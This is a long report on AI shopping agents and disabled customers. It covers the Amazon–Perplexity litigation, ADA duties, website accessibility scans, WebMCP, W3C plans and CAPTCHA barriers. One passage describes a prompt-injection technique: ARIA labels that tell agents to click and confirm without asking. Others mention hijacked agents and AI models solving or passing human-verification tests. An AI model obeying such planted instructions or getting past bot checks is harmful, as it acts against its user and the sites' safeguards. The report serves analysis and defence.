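Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, complaining that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. It now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on what those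 servers do.

### What the ruling leaves open

Amazon can still block agents. The ruling lifted an order against Perplexity but imposed no duty on Amazon, which has since blocked Meta's Muse. A disabled customer whose agent is blocked this way is no better off than she was before August.

Amazon can also enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points to a footnote in which the court said so. An earlier case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, suggests that a contract claim can succeed even when a CFAA claim runs into trouble. hiQ collected public data from LinkedIn profiles and won its CFAA argument in the Ninth Circuit, but it then lost on breach of contract and faced a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. Wilson Sonsini lists further claims that the court didn't rule out, including interference with property or business relationships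 and breaking digital locks.

According to *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, Amazon's terms also let it close the accounts of customers who use agents in forbidden ways. Wu found no sign in the record that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant. But losing an account would be more serious for a disabled customer who relies on home delivery than for someone who can walk to another shop.

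The customer's own liability under the CFAA is also unsettled. The court rejected a reading that could have made her an accomplice, but under its own reading she is the one who enters Amazon's computers, so if anyone lacks authorization, she does. The court didn't decide whether she is authorized when she uses her own account through an agent that Amazon forbids.

Prosecution looks very unlikely. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a database for a forbidden purpose hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. Wu infers that a customer who may enter a shop's website doesn't lose that right by choosing the wrong software. *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision under the California statute, supports his inference. A support company had used forbidden automated tools to download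 files that its clients were entitled to have, and the court held that this method didn't make the downloads unlawful under that statute. Still, the Supreme Court left open whether limits in contracts or policies can ever determine who is authorized.

Finally, the ruling may not protect agents that run in the cloud. Comet runs on the user's own computer, unlike OpenAI's cloud browser, and the court expressly declined to say what would happen if a company had more control over its agent. A blind customer may not know where her agent's browser runs, and she needs the agent for the same reason either way.

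Wu proposes that courts ask whose task the agent is carrying out. If it is the user's, courts should presume that the company behind the agent shares her right to access a website, wherever the agent runs. The website could overcome that presumption by showing that the company had used her session for its own purposes. Wu includes both accessibility tools and shopping agents among the software that deserves this treatment.

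His test fits the tool argument much better than one based on where a server is located. Its weakness, which he acknowledges, is that the website never sees the user's instructions. He thinks the website could examine the agent's requests and get the rest during a lawsuit, but a shop has to decide in seconds whether to accept an order. The test also doesn't account for a hijacked agent, which acts for a criminal rather than for the user or the company.

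### Whether disability law requires a shop to admit an agent

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) might require a shop to let a disabled customer use her AI agent. It requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless a change would fundamentally alter what the business offers. If the shop bans AI agents, an exception for her would be a change to its policy.

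No court appears to have applied this duty to an AI agent, so the best guides are older cases and rules about golf carts, Segways and dogs. She would also have to show that the ADA covers the website, which in the Ninth Circuit requires a connection to a physical place. That should be easier against Walmart than against an online-only shop.

Casey Martin, a professional golfer, had a circulatory disorder that made it painful and dangerous for him to walk a course, but the PGA Tour required players to walk. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Tour had to let him use a golf cart because walking wasn't essential to the game. A supermarket that blocked a disabled customer's agent would similarly have trouble persuading a court that clicking is essential to buying groceries. A business would have a stronger defence where doing the task personally, or no faster than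 other people, is part of what it offers, as in an online exam or a first-come, first-served ticket sale.

A shop could also say the customer doesn't need an agent because she can order by phone. Disney made a similar argument in *Baughman v. Walt Disney World* (2012), when it told a woman with muscular dystrophy that she could use a wheelchair or scooter at Disneyland instead of a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the Segway could be necessary even if she could visit without it. Disney had to consider whether newer technology could bring her visit closer to what other guests enjoy, though it could still try to prove that Segways were unsafe in its park.

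Federal rules on mobility devices take a similar approach. A business must admit wheelchairs wherever pedestrians can go. It must also let people with mobility disabilities use Segways and other powered devices unless it can show that a type of device can't operate safely on its premises. It may ask for credible assurance that the person needs the device because of a disability. These rules don't cover software, but they would be a sensible model for it. While a screen reader is like a wheelchair, an agent is more like a Segway, a product for the general public that some disabled people need and that a business should have to produce evidence to exclude.

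The rules on service animals limit what a business can check before letting a dog in. When it isn't obvious what the dog is for, staff may ask whether the customer needs it because of a disability and what task it performs, but they can't demand papers. They can remove a dog that is out of control if its handler doesn't correct it. A website could likewise admit agents and remove any that misbehave. But a hijacked agent is harder to spot than a misbehaving dog, because it may look like any other customer until it sends a laptop to a stranger's address.

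The Voting Rights Act lets a voter who needs help because of a disability choose her helper, but she can't choose her employer or a representative of her union, who may want to influence her vote. An AI agent raises the same worry if its developer earns money from what the customer buys.

The ADA also requires businesses to provide aids that make communication effective, and its regulations list screen reader software and qualified readers as examples. This duty is less useful to a customer who wants to bring her own agent, because the business makes the final choice of aid as long as the aid works. A shop might offer its own shopping agent and refuse hers. If every shop did this, she would have to learn a different agent for each one, and each agent would belong to the company selling to her.

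In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 similarly requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and to consider their needs before a customer complains.

Security would probably be the shop's main defence. ADA regulations allow a business to impose requirements that are necessary for safe operation, but it must base them on actual risks, not speculation. The regulators seem to have had physical danger in mind, so a court would first have to decide whether account theft and fraudulent orders count as safety risks. If they do, the shop could cite Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-6 Astra, and the customer could answer with Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, in which the safeguards held. Because such evidence varies so much between products, it would support a ban on a particular agent far better than a ban on all agents.

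## The case for repairing websites before relying on agents

Accessibility specialists often object that the arguments for checks and for agents both take inaccessible websites as given. A blind customer needs an agent to order groceries only because the shop's website is badly made. If the shop repaired it, she could place the order herself, and there would be no agent for anyone to block or hijack.

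Repairs could remove many of the barriers in her $78.40 order. The shop could replace the picture puzzle with a check she can pass, label the field for the one-time code, and list the almond milk's ingredients as text. Her bank could fix its app. Without an agent, she would not need the site permission or the purchase approval. Repair would give her both fewer barriers and less risk, which neither rival view does.

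These specialists also warn businesses not to use agents as an excuse for leaving their websites inaccessible. A shop that can tell disabled customers to use an agent has less reason to label its buttons. If the buttons stay unlabeled, disabled customers who can't afford an agent, or won't trust one with their bank details, can't use the site. Valkhof (2026), in *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target*, complains that people are left to describe what they want to a chat service that costs $20 a month.

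### A yearly scan of a million home pages

WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, runs a program called WAVE every year on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WAVE checks each page after it loads for WCAG failures that software can reliably detect. WebAIM (2025) found at least one such failure on 94.8% of pages, and an average of 51 per page. Six kinds of failure made up 96% of the total.

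| Error | Share of home pages, 2025 | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text too faint against its background | 79.1% | People with low vision can't read it |
| Picture without a text description | 55.5% | A screen reader user doesn't learn what it shows |
| Form field without a label | 48.2% | A screen reader user has to guess what to type |
| Link without text | 45.4% | A screen reader user can't tell where it leads |
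| Button without text | 29.6% | A screen reader user can't tell what it does |
| Page language not stated | 15.8% | A screen reader may use the wrong pronunciation |

*This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the share of failing pages rose to 95.9% in 2026. The share was 97.8% in 2019, so seven years of effort have lowered it by less than two percentage points. Ott suspects the latest rise is normal variation, but the average number of errors also rose by about 10%, to 56.1 per page.

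A page can fail because of one pale caption, and 23.4% of the pages in the 2025 scan had five errors or fewer, so the headline figure doesn't show that disabled people can't use 95% of websites. The scan also misses some problems. WAVE can detect whether a picture has a description but not whether the description is useful, so the shop that never told Watson whether a jumper was ribbed might pass. The scan covers only home pages, so it would miss problems at checkout, where Taylor gives up.

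The scan can miss barriers such as cookie pop-ups. Sites that used OneTrust, a common cookie-consent tool, averaged only 36.8 errors. But a reader who builds aids for disabled people, commenting on WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026), said cookie pop-ups are a barrier on almost every new site for someone who needs 10 to 15 seconds to click a button.

Shopping sites had the most errors of any category in 2025, averaging 71.2 compared with 37.2 for government sites. Pages with reCAPTCHA, Google's human-verification test, had 12.1 more errors than average. WebAIM doesn't claim that the test caused the extra errors, but a customer who encounters a CAPTCHA is likely to be on a site with other problems too.

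Developers have known how to fix all six common errors for years. *Tolerating Inaccessibility* argues that these errors persist partly because organisations find it easy to overlook the effects on disabled people. If so, better technology alone won't get rid of them.

### The precedent of overlays

Companies have sold website owners a technological shortcut before, the accessibility overlay. This is a script that the owner adds to a site, often by pasting in a single line of code. It alters each page in the visitor's browser, for example by filling in missing labels with guesses, but leaves the faulty page underneath unchanged. It usually also adds a toolbar for changing text size and contrast.

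Many of the people overlays were meant to help disliked them. In a 2021 WebAIM survey of people who work in accessibility, 72% of the disabled respondents rated overlays as not very effective or not effective at all. These professionals have a commercial reason to dislike a cheap substitute for their services, but blind people outside the field also complained, often because an overlay interfered with their screen reader.

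One seller, accessiBe, claimed that its AI-powered overlay could make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against the company and a settlement. The FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated and that accessiBe had passed off paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made the order final in April 2025, according to its *accessiBe Inc* case summary. The order bans misleading claims about the product. It also requires accessiBe to tell customers about certain limits of its automated products before they commit to paying, according to the FTC's letters to public commenters.

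Because accessiBe settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The case was also about advertising, so it did not address what websites must do for disabled visitors. *Overlays' false claims finally get their due*, an accessibility specialist's newsletter, argues that other overlay companies deceived customers in similar ways and that only skilled developers can make a site comply. Many specialists sell such development work and so stand to gain from this argument, though the FTC's complaint gives some independent support to the claim of deception.

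A website's owner installs an overlay for every visitor, whereas a user chooses her own agent and can turn it off. Agents are also far more capable than overlays, since they can look at a screenshot when the page's code doesn't identify something. But if a shop leaves two buttons unlabelled, an agent still has to work out which one buys a bag of coffee and which one starts a monthly subscription, even though the shop knows and could have labelled them.

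### What the law requires of websites

The European Accessibility Act, which took effect on 28 June 2025, requires many consumer services in the European Union, including online shops and banking, to be accessible, though it exempts the smallest service businesses. It also covers these services' identification, security and payment functions, so a shop that repairs its product pages still doesn't comply if a blind customer can't get through the security check.

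*Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), an article by the web agency Agiledrop, discusses the European Accessibility Act alongside WebAIM's disappointing 2026 results. Those results are weak evidence of whether the Act works, because WebAIM scanned home pages from all over the world only eight months after the Act took effect, and most of them probably belong to organisations outside the EU.

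In the United States, the Justice Department adopted a rule in April 2024 that requires state and local governments' websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, the middle of its three levels. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a similar rule for organisations that receive its funding. Both departments have since postponed their deadlines by about a year. The Justice Department published its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) four days before larger governments were due to comply. Deque's *NFB sues DOJ and HHS over deadline extensions* (2026) gives the dates for the other groups.

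| Who must comply | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| State and local governments serving 50,000 people or more | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |
| Recipients of health department funds with 15 or more employees | May 11, 2026 | May 11, 2027 |
| Recipients with fewer than 15 employees | May 10, 2027 | May 10, 2028 |

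The National Federation of the Blind, an advocacy organisation, sued both departments on May 21, 2026. It claims they acted arbitrarily and broke the law by changing the deadlines without first asking for public comment, according to a summary by the lawyers Jenkins and Vu (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, so governments should assume the later dates apply. The complaint, *NFB v. DOJ* (National Federation of the Blind, 2026), lists services that blind people struggle to use in the meantime, such as registering to vote, seeing a doctor by video and enrolling for unemployment benefits.

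Even full compliance would leave gaps. The Justice Department's rule doesn't apply to a private supermarket, whose duties under the ADA are less specific. Both rules also use a version of WCAG written before the guidelines limited puzzles and memory tests at login.

### Groceries and benefits today

One objection to repairing websites first is that people can't wait. If the share of failing home pages kept falling at its average rate since 2019, it would take about 350 years to reach zero. Progress is unlikely to stay linear for that long, but a customer who needs dinner tonight can't wait for the repairs. Someone who has just lost her job may find that her state's benefits site doesn't have to be accessible until April 2027, while an agent could help her apply this week. Taking the agent away to keep pressure on the state would punish her for the state's failure.

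Repairing a website also can't replace everything an agent does. A switch user on a fully accessible page may still have to wait while the highlight moves through forty items. Someone overwhelmed by a choice of thirty loaves will still be overwhelmed when the page listing them is accessible. Repair helps most when a person's main obstacle is missing or faulty information, as it often is for screen reader users, and less when the obstacle is the amount of work.

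It is unclear how often agents finish purchases. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) reports figures from HUMAN Security showing that about 79% of agent visits in June 2026 landed on product and search pages and only 2.3% on checkout and payment pages. HUMAN sells protection against bots and measured only its own network. The checkout figure could also be low because users prefer to complete the payment themselves, or because safety checks stopped their agents. The figures do not separate disabled users from other users.

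### Whether agents will bring repairs with them

Many specialists want both better websites and useful agents, and the two goals overlap because agents often read the same structure as screen readers. An unlabelled field on a shop's website can lead an agent to enter a phone number where the postcode should go. If the shop loses enough sales this way, it has a commercial reason to add the label, which also helps screen reader users.

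This incentive has limits. Of the 51 errors on an average home page in 2025, about 30 were cases of faint text, which makes no difference to an agent that reads the code. Developers may also make matters worse by adding more ARIA to help agents. Home pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. The difference is probably partly because complicated pages use more ARIA, but a wrong label can mislead a screen reader user more than a missing one.

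Businesses may also be able to serve agents without changing their pages. WebMCP, a proposed web technology, lets a site publish functions for agents to call directly. A shop could offer a function called "add to basket" that takes a product and a quantity and specifies the exact format of each, so the agent wouldn't need the button. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) described the technology in September 2026 as a draft from a W3C community group, not a standard, although Chrome was running a trial and ChatGPT's built-in browser supported it.

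Apple's WebKit team, which develops Safari's browser engine, opposes the WebMCP proposal. Grigsby (2026) quotes its reasoning in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. The team argues that if an agent can't use a page, the site should fix the HTML and ARIA that everyone shares. It considers an agent acting for a user to be "in effect, assistive technology", which a site shouldn't single out for different treatment. That puts the team partly in the tool camp as well as the repair camp. It also objects to the proposal's statement that WebMCP "is not designed for ingestion by accessibility technology".

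*Why WebMCP matters* (Weiss, 2026) defends the proposal. Weiss has a stake in it because he helped build WebMCP tools for Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. The early agents he saw working from page code or screenshots were slow and had trouble navigating the site, and he expects agents that call a site's functions directly to be faster, cheaper and more reliable. He also wants agents to work inside a browser so that the user can take over at any point. But a blind customer who takes over gets the ordinary page. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, the home pages of shops on Shopify averaged 69.6 accessibility errors, though the shops may have introduced many of them.

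Websites can support agents without neglecting people. Gustafson, in *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, proposes that developers write labels for people and that browsers pass the same labels to agents, with separate instructions only where the labels aren't enough. Valkhof would have browsers show a page's WebMCP functions to human visitors too. If that worked with a switch, a customer could select "add to basket" without waiting for the highlight to reach it.

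### The W3C's plans for agents

Le Hegaret, who leads technical strategy at the W3C, proposes an Agentic Web Working Group to handle matters such as agents' identity and permissions and how WebMCP should relate to HTML and ARIA. His paper is a basis for discussion and does not bind browser makers or websites. Its nine-point declaration includes "Accessibility for people comes first", according to Accessibility.build's *W3C's AI Era Paper* (2026). Another point opposes channels for AI that replace the human web, and critics fear WebMCP could become one.

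The most concrete proposal on accessibility is guidance against hiding instructions to agents in ARIA labels. The German article *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (KIberblick, 2026) gives the example of a label that tells agents to click a button first and confirm without asking. A screen reader would read this to a blind visitor instead of the button's proper name, and an agent might obey it. According to Accessibility.build, groups whose technologies agents already use would also write two lists, one covering what agents need to work properly and the other users' safety and control. If the lists conflicted, users would take priority.

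Flanagan reports that the new group's draft charter lists two of the W3C's accessibility groups, including the one responsible for ARIA, among those it should coordinate with. The paper asks for real consent before important actions, warns about confirmation fatigue, and suggests spending limits and permissions that users can withdraw. Accessibility.build approves of the principles but complains that the passages on consent, payments and handing control back to the user were written without disabled people in mind. These passages matter most to a customer whose screen reader hasn't announced that her agent is waiting for approval.

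## Whether a human-verification test can spare disabled people

The puzzle in the $78.40 grocery order is meant to keep programs out, but the customer may fail it even though she is human. The shop can't observe whether a visitor is human, only what the visitor does, so it sets a task and admits only visitors who complete it.

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining CAPTCHA* that the idea behind it was economic, which meant choosing a task that takes very little effort for a person and a lot for software. This works only as long as being able to do the task is a good sign of being human. If 95% of sighted customers, 10% of programs and no blind customers can solve a picture puzzle, a program is more likely than a blind customer to pass as human.

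Text labels can fix a faulty button but not a human-verification puzzle, because other programs can read any text that a screen reader can speak. A description good enough to let a blind customer solve the puzzle would also give the answer to the software the shop wants to stop. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note on alternatives to these tests, describes text as "good for assistive technologies, but just as good for robots".

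### Who fails which test

| Test | What the visitor does | Who is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Types the letters in a warped picture | Blind and low-vision people, people with dyslexia |
| Picture grid | Selects every picture that shows, say, a car | Blind and low-vision people, people whose brains have trouble processing images |
| Audio | Types the words or digits in a noisy recording | Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, many people with cognitive disabilities |
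| Logic or arithmetic | Solves a sum or a riddle | People with dyscalculia (difficulty with numbers) or other learning disabilities |
| Dragging | Slides a piece into a gap | Blind people, switch users, people with a tremor |
| Checkbox | Ticks "I'm not a robot" while software examines the browser and the visitor's behaviour | People whose assistive technology makes them look automated |
| Background score | Nothing | The same people, who may never learn why the site refused them |

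Websites added audio tests for people who couldn't see the visual ones. The recordings have to be hard for speech recognition software, so they are hard for everyone. In 2003, four people with good hearing tried Hotmail's audio test at a news site's request, and none of them could understand it. A sighted visitor can look at a distorted word for as long as she likes, but anyone who misses a digit in a recording has to replay it or start a new one. According to Google's instructions for screen reader users, a wrong answer leads to another recording, and a successful verification expires after a while.

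A deafblind customer can use neither the picture nor the recording. She may read with a braille display, but it needs text, which the site is withholding. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 115 of 1,780 respondents (6.5%) were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing. Some of them can probably hear well enough for an audio test, and the sample isn't representative, but the group is too large to ignore.

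A plain-text riddle or sum would work in speech, in braille and on screen, but it would exclude people with dyscalculia and some other cognitive disabilities. It would also stop hardly any programs, since this is the easiest kind of puzzle for software and today's language models can do simple arithmetic.

Tests that ask people to drag a piece have a similar problem. A designer could let people move the piece with a keyboard and have the screen reader announce its position, but the W3C note warns that such support may also give programs an unintended way to complete the task.

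### Why assistive technology can look automated

A screen reader user can tick a checkbox, but ticking it was not always enough to pass the test. According to the W3C note, version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA also collected data on mouse movements, keyboard use, browser plugins and six months of Google cookies, and used them to judge whether the visitor was human. Visitors who looked human went straight through, while doubtful ones got a puzzle.

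Assistive technology changes much of that evidence, leaving traces similar to those of a program. A blind person may never move the mouse. If the highlight on a switch user's screen advances once a second, the gaps between her presses will tend to be whole numbers of seconds. A password manager fills in a whole login at once.

The W3C note reported in 2021 that people who navigate by keyboard were widely getting the old picture puzzles instead of a simple box to tick. Its editors' trials on Google's test page mostly went well, so the keyboard probably wasn't the only cause. Private browsing and blocked cookies could also bring up a puzzle. Some people who then asked for the audio version were refused with the message "Your computer or network may be sending automated queries," which left blind visitors with no test they could take.

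In 2018 Google released reCAPTCHA version 3, which scores each visitor in the background and never interrupts. W3C prefers tests of this kind because there is no task to fail. However, the website still has to decide what to do with a middling score, and can still show an old-style puzzle. Background scoring also requires a lot of personal data. A customer could avoid being mistaken for a program by telling the site that she uses a screen reader, but a program could make the same claim, and according to W3C's note, disabled people are generally reluctant to reveal a disability online.

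All of these are errors in which a site misclassifies a person as a program. A more accurate test would make fewer of them, but it wouldn't help a customer who shops through an agent. Her agent really is a program, so a perfectly accurate test would block it every time.

### What surveys and trials have measured

The best-known evidence that CAPTCHAs are a serious barrier comes from WebAIM's surveys of screen reader users. In *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024), 1,539 people picked the three most troublesome items from a list of twelve. CAPTCHA came first "by a notable margin", ahead of menus that don't work as expected, unclear links and missing picture descriptions. Respondents with disabilities were twice as likely to choose it as those without. The ranking had barely changed in 14 years.

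The 2024 ranking of barriers is still the latest, because the published results of the 2026 survey don't include one. The 2024 ranking is limited because WebAIM didn't control who answered. WebAIM also described the CAPTCHA item as images of text, so the ranking doesn't show how people feel about checkboxes or background scores. Only 34 respondents reported a motor disability, so the ranking provides very little information about switch users.

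Ranking tests by annoyance doesn't show how often people fail them. The clearest figures on failure rates among blind people date from 2009, when researchers collected ten audio CAPTCHAs from sites such as Google, Facebook and PayPal and had 89 blind and 73 sighted people try them remotely. A11y Paradise's *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, a summary of the experiment, identifies a design fault that made the tests harder. A sighted person can see the picture and the answer box together, but a blind person had to start the recording and then move to the answer box while her screen reader talked over the recording.

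The numbers appear in a later review by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. People got 80% of the visual tests right, in 9.9 seconds on average, but only 39% to 43% of the audio ones. Blind participants needed about 51 seconds for each audio test, and sighted participants about 23. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and takes as long as the first, a blind visitor needs two and a half attempts on average, or a little over two minutes. A sighted visitor using the visual tests needs about 12 seconds.

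Audio tests have changed since 2009, but they remain difficult. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 63 people passed deployed audio CAPTCHAs 61.9% of the time on the first attempt. That figure is for people in general, so it can't replace the 2009 figures for blind people.

Better audio designs exist. In *Blind and Human*, Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues developed four audio tests because the usual ones were slower and less accurate than visual tests. They recruited 67 people with visual impairments to try them, but only 33 completed all three sessions. People who struggled may have been more likely to leave, which is a reason to be cautious about the results. *Human-Centric Audio CAPTCHA for the Visually Impaired* describes a test that people complete by listening and speaking. Among 47 participants with visual impairments, success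 rose by 70% and the time needed fell by 95% compared with existing systems. Some who had relied on a sighted helper could now manage alone. But this test excludes people who can't hear or can't speak.

*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) compares a test based on thermal images with reCAPTCHA, but the comparison is less useful than it looks. The 50 volunteers included 20 with visual impairments, but the researchers reported that group's results with and without glasses, which suggests that many had low vision and few were blind. They also timed reCAPTCHA from when the challenge appeared but their own test only from when the thermal image had been submitted, so any time spent taking the image wasn't counted.

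CAPTCHAs can also delay people who use agents. *AgentBay* (2025) reports that agents failed 36% of the CAPTCHAs they encountered online, and that a person who took over needed 15 to 20 seconds on average. Nothing indicates that the people taking over were disabled, and this estimate is least realistic for the customers who most need an agent.

### What WCAG permits at login

WCAG has long made an exception for CAPTCHAs. A site doesn't have to give the answer in text, but it must label the picture as a CAPTCHA and offer another version that uses a different sense. Sites usually offer a picture and a recording.

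WCAG 2.2 added two rules on logging in. Both concern a "cognitive function test", which it defines as a task that requires the user to remember, manipulate or transcribe information. Examples include remembering a password, copying out a code, doing a sum or solving a puzzle, but not giving one's own name, email address or phone number.

Criterion 3.3.8, at level AA, forbids a site to require such a test at any step of a login unless that step offers at least one of these:

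- **Alternative:** another way to log in that doesn't depend on a cognitive function test.
- **Mechanism:** something that helps the user complete the test, such as letting a password manager fill in the field or letting her paste a code.
- **Object recognition:** the test is to recognise objects.
- **Personal content:** the test is to identify a picture, sound or other non-text item that the user gave the site earlier.

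Criterion 3.3.9, at the stricter level AAA, is the same rule without the last two exceptions, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)*. Laws that refer to WCAG usually require only AA, so most sites can still use both exceptions.

W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* gives examples of login methods that the criterion does and doesn't allow. "Select all images with cars" is allowed because it only requires recognizing objects. Multiplying the number of cats by the number of dogs isn't allowed, because that goes beyond recognition, and neither is turning a model walrus to face the way a hand is pointing. An audio recording that the user must transcribe doesn't count as an alternative, since transcribing is also a cognitive function test. A fingerprint, a hardware key or a prompt to approve the login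 on a phone is allowed. A one-time code is allowed if the user can paste it, but not if the site splits it into six boxes and accepts only the first pasted digit.

The British government guide *3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (AA)* uses "What is nineteen plus eighty-four?" as its example of a test that fails 3.3.8. It suggests replacing the sum with an object recognition test, such as a grid of cars, which passes. The change would help someone with dyscalculia, but it could shut out a blind customer who can hear the sum through her screen reader and answer it but can't see the grid.

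WCAG criterion 3.3.8 covers cognitive disabilities, while an older criterion covers blindness by requiring an alternative test that uses a different sense. A site can meet both by asking users to pick out cars in a grid of images and offering an audio test as the alternative, but a deafblind customer could not use either.

The exceptions for tests that use object recognition or personal pictures are hard to defend, even for people with cognitive disabilities. A rule that allows image tests does little for someone who has trouble making sense of images. W3C comes close to admitting this in its guidance, which says that these tests don't fully support people with cognitive disabilities and "should be avoided if possible".

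Criterion 3.3.8 is also narrow in scope. It covers logging in to an existing account, including recovering a lost password, and it applies even if the puzzle appears only after several failed attempts. It doesn't cover opening an account. A shop with an accessible login could also still block a logged-in customer with a puzzle when she searches for a product or tries to pay, because the criterion covers those puzzles only if they are part of confirming who she is.

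### What the tests still keep out

Recent tests of AI models cast doubt on whether CAPTCHAs stop nearly all abuse. If they did, a shop could at least argue that excluding disabled people had some benefit. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, tested leading models from late 2025 on some existing puzzles and then on 27 kinds they had designed to defeat agents. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on imitations of ten common CAPTCHA types. The table shows their results alongside those for deployed audio tests.

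| Test | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Existing puzzle: select an animal (Liu and colleagues) | 100% for leading models | No figure |
| Existing puzzle: "Bingo", which involves completing a row (Liu and colleagues) | 80% to 90% for leading models | No figure |
| Ten imitation types on a clean page (Song and colleagues) | 90.0% for the best model | No figure |
| Eight of those types, with a check on how the visitor reached the answer (Song and colleagues) | 45.0% for the best model | No figure |
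| 27 new kinds of visual puzzle (Liu and colleagues) | 5.9% for the best model | 98.8% in one group, 85.2% in another |
| Deployed audio tests | 42% and 50% for two kinds of AI solver | 61.9% at the first attempt |

The models in the table are several months to a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. Sites can't count on bots being slower than people either. Searles and colleagues found in 2023 that bots were faster on every type of test they compared except reCAPTCHA's picture test, where the two were about equally fast.

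The new visual puzzles appear to restore the gap between people and software, partly because Liu and colleagues selected for it. They kept a kind of puzzle only if a strong model had failed it more than 70% of the time in a pilot and people had passed it more than 90% of the time. The gap may also be fragile. When the researchers gave one model a short hint for each kind of puzzle, its success rate on one kind rose from 15% to 100%, though its results on most of the others barely changed.

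The people who passed 98.8% of the new puzzles had a background in computer science. Eight people without one passed 85.2%, and the oldest, in their eighties, passed 18 of 27. Many of the puzzles depend on seeing depth, shadows or motion, on dragging pieces, or on clicking dots before they vanish. A blind person would fail almost all of them, and a switch user would miss the dots. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people disproportionately, and suggest real deployments could offer alternatives in another form.

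The problem with that suggestion, as with any CAPTCHA that offers a choice of versions, is that attackers can choose too. If a site pairs a visual puzzle that software passes 6% of the time with an audio test that software passes 50% of the time, attackers will use the audio test. The site can accept the weaker protection or withdraw the audio version, as Google appears to have done for visitors it suspected.

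Tests are harder for current models when they also check how the visitor reached the answer. On the eight types for which Song and colleagues added such a check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. The rules rewarded evidence such as clicks near the centre of a target and continuous dragging. Song and colleagues didn't test any people, but someone who moves a puzzle piece with arrow keys or a switch produces no continuous drag, so a site that adopted these rules could lock out a disabled person who had solved the puzzle.

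Individual incidents give mixed evidence. In July 2025, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT agent had ticked a "Verify you are human" box during an ordinary task, commenting as it worked that it had to prove it wasn't a bot. The box belonged to Cloudflare, which protects websites. As with Google's checkbox, the background signals mattered more than the click, and the agent's signals evidently weren't suspicious enough to trigger a puzzle. A single screenshot doesn't show how often agents pass this way.

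In September 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published a security report that included a transcript of a powerful, restricted-access Claude model failing to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. According to Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the model kept returning to the same images and doubting its conclusions until the test expired. Capelouto (2026) also reported the episode in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*. So some puzzles still stop some very capable models, but a site can't easily tell which puzzles will do so next month.

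A test that software often passes can still be useful, because it is meant to make attacks more expensive. Running GPT-5.2 on 135 of the new puzzles cost $3,122, or about $23 each, which is likely more than most stolen shopping accounts are worth. At a 50% pass rate the deterrent is much weaker, since a thief with 10,000 stolen passwords needs only about two attempts for each. Liu and colleagues regard even that rate as a critical failure, because a single success may expose private data. Attackers can also pay people to solve the puzzles, as the W3C note points out, so a test that fails to stop a thief may still block a blind customer.

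Sites can instead target the conduct that worries them. The W3C note's suggestions include limiting what a new account can do, filtering spam, and making a suspicious visitor's computer carry out a demanding calculation. None of these depends on sight or hearing, although the calculation may slow down an old computer. Another suggestion is the honeypot, a form field hidden from view that simple bots fill in. Hilton labelled its version "This field is for robots only. Please leave blank" so that screen reader users who came across it would know what to do. An AI agent can read that label too, so a disabled customer's agent would get through and a honeypot now catches only cruder programs. Those programs may still make up most of the ones that try stolen passwords in bulk. Sites could also replace the puzzle with tokens or credentials.

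### Amazon's text-message link

A check can exclude disabled people without containing any puzzle. Amazon's Disability Access Line is a telephone service that helps disabled customers with products, orders and returns. It now sometimes requires callers to confirm their account by opening a link in a text message and finding a button on the web page. On July 14, 2026, the American Council of the Blind's convention adopted a resolution protesting this requirement (*2026 Resolutions*, 2026).

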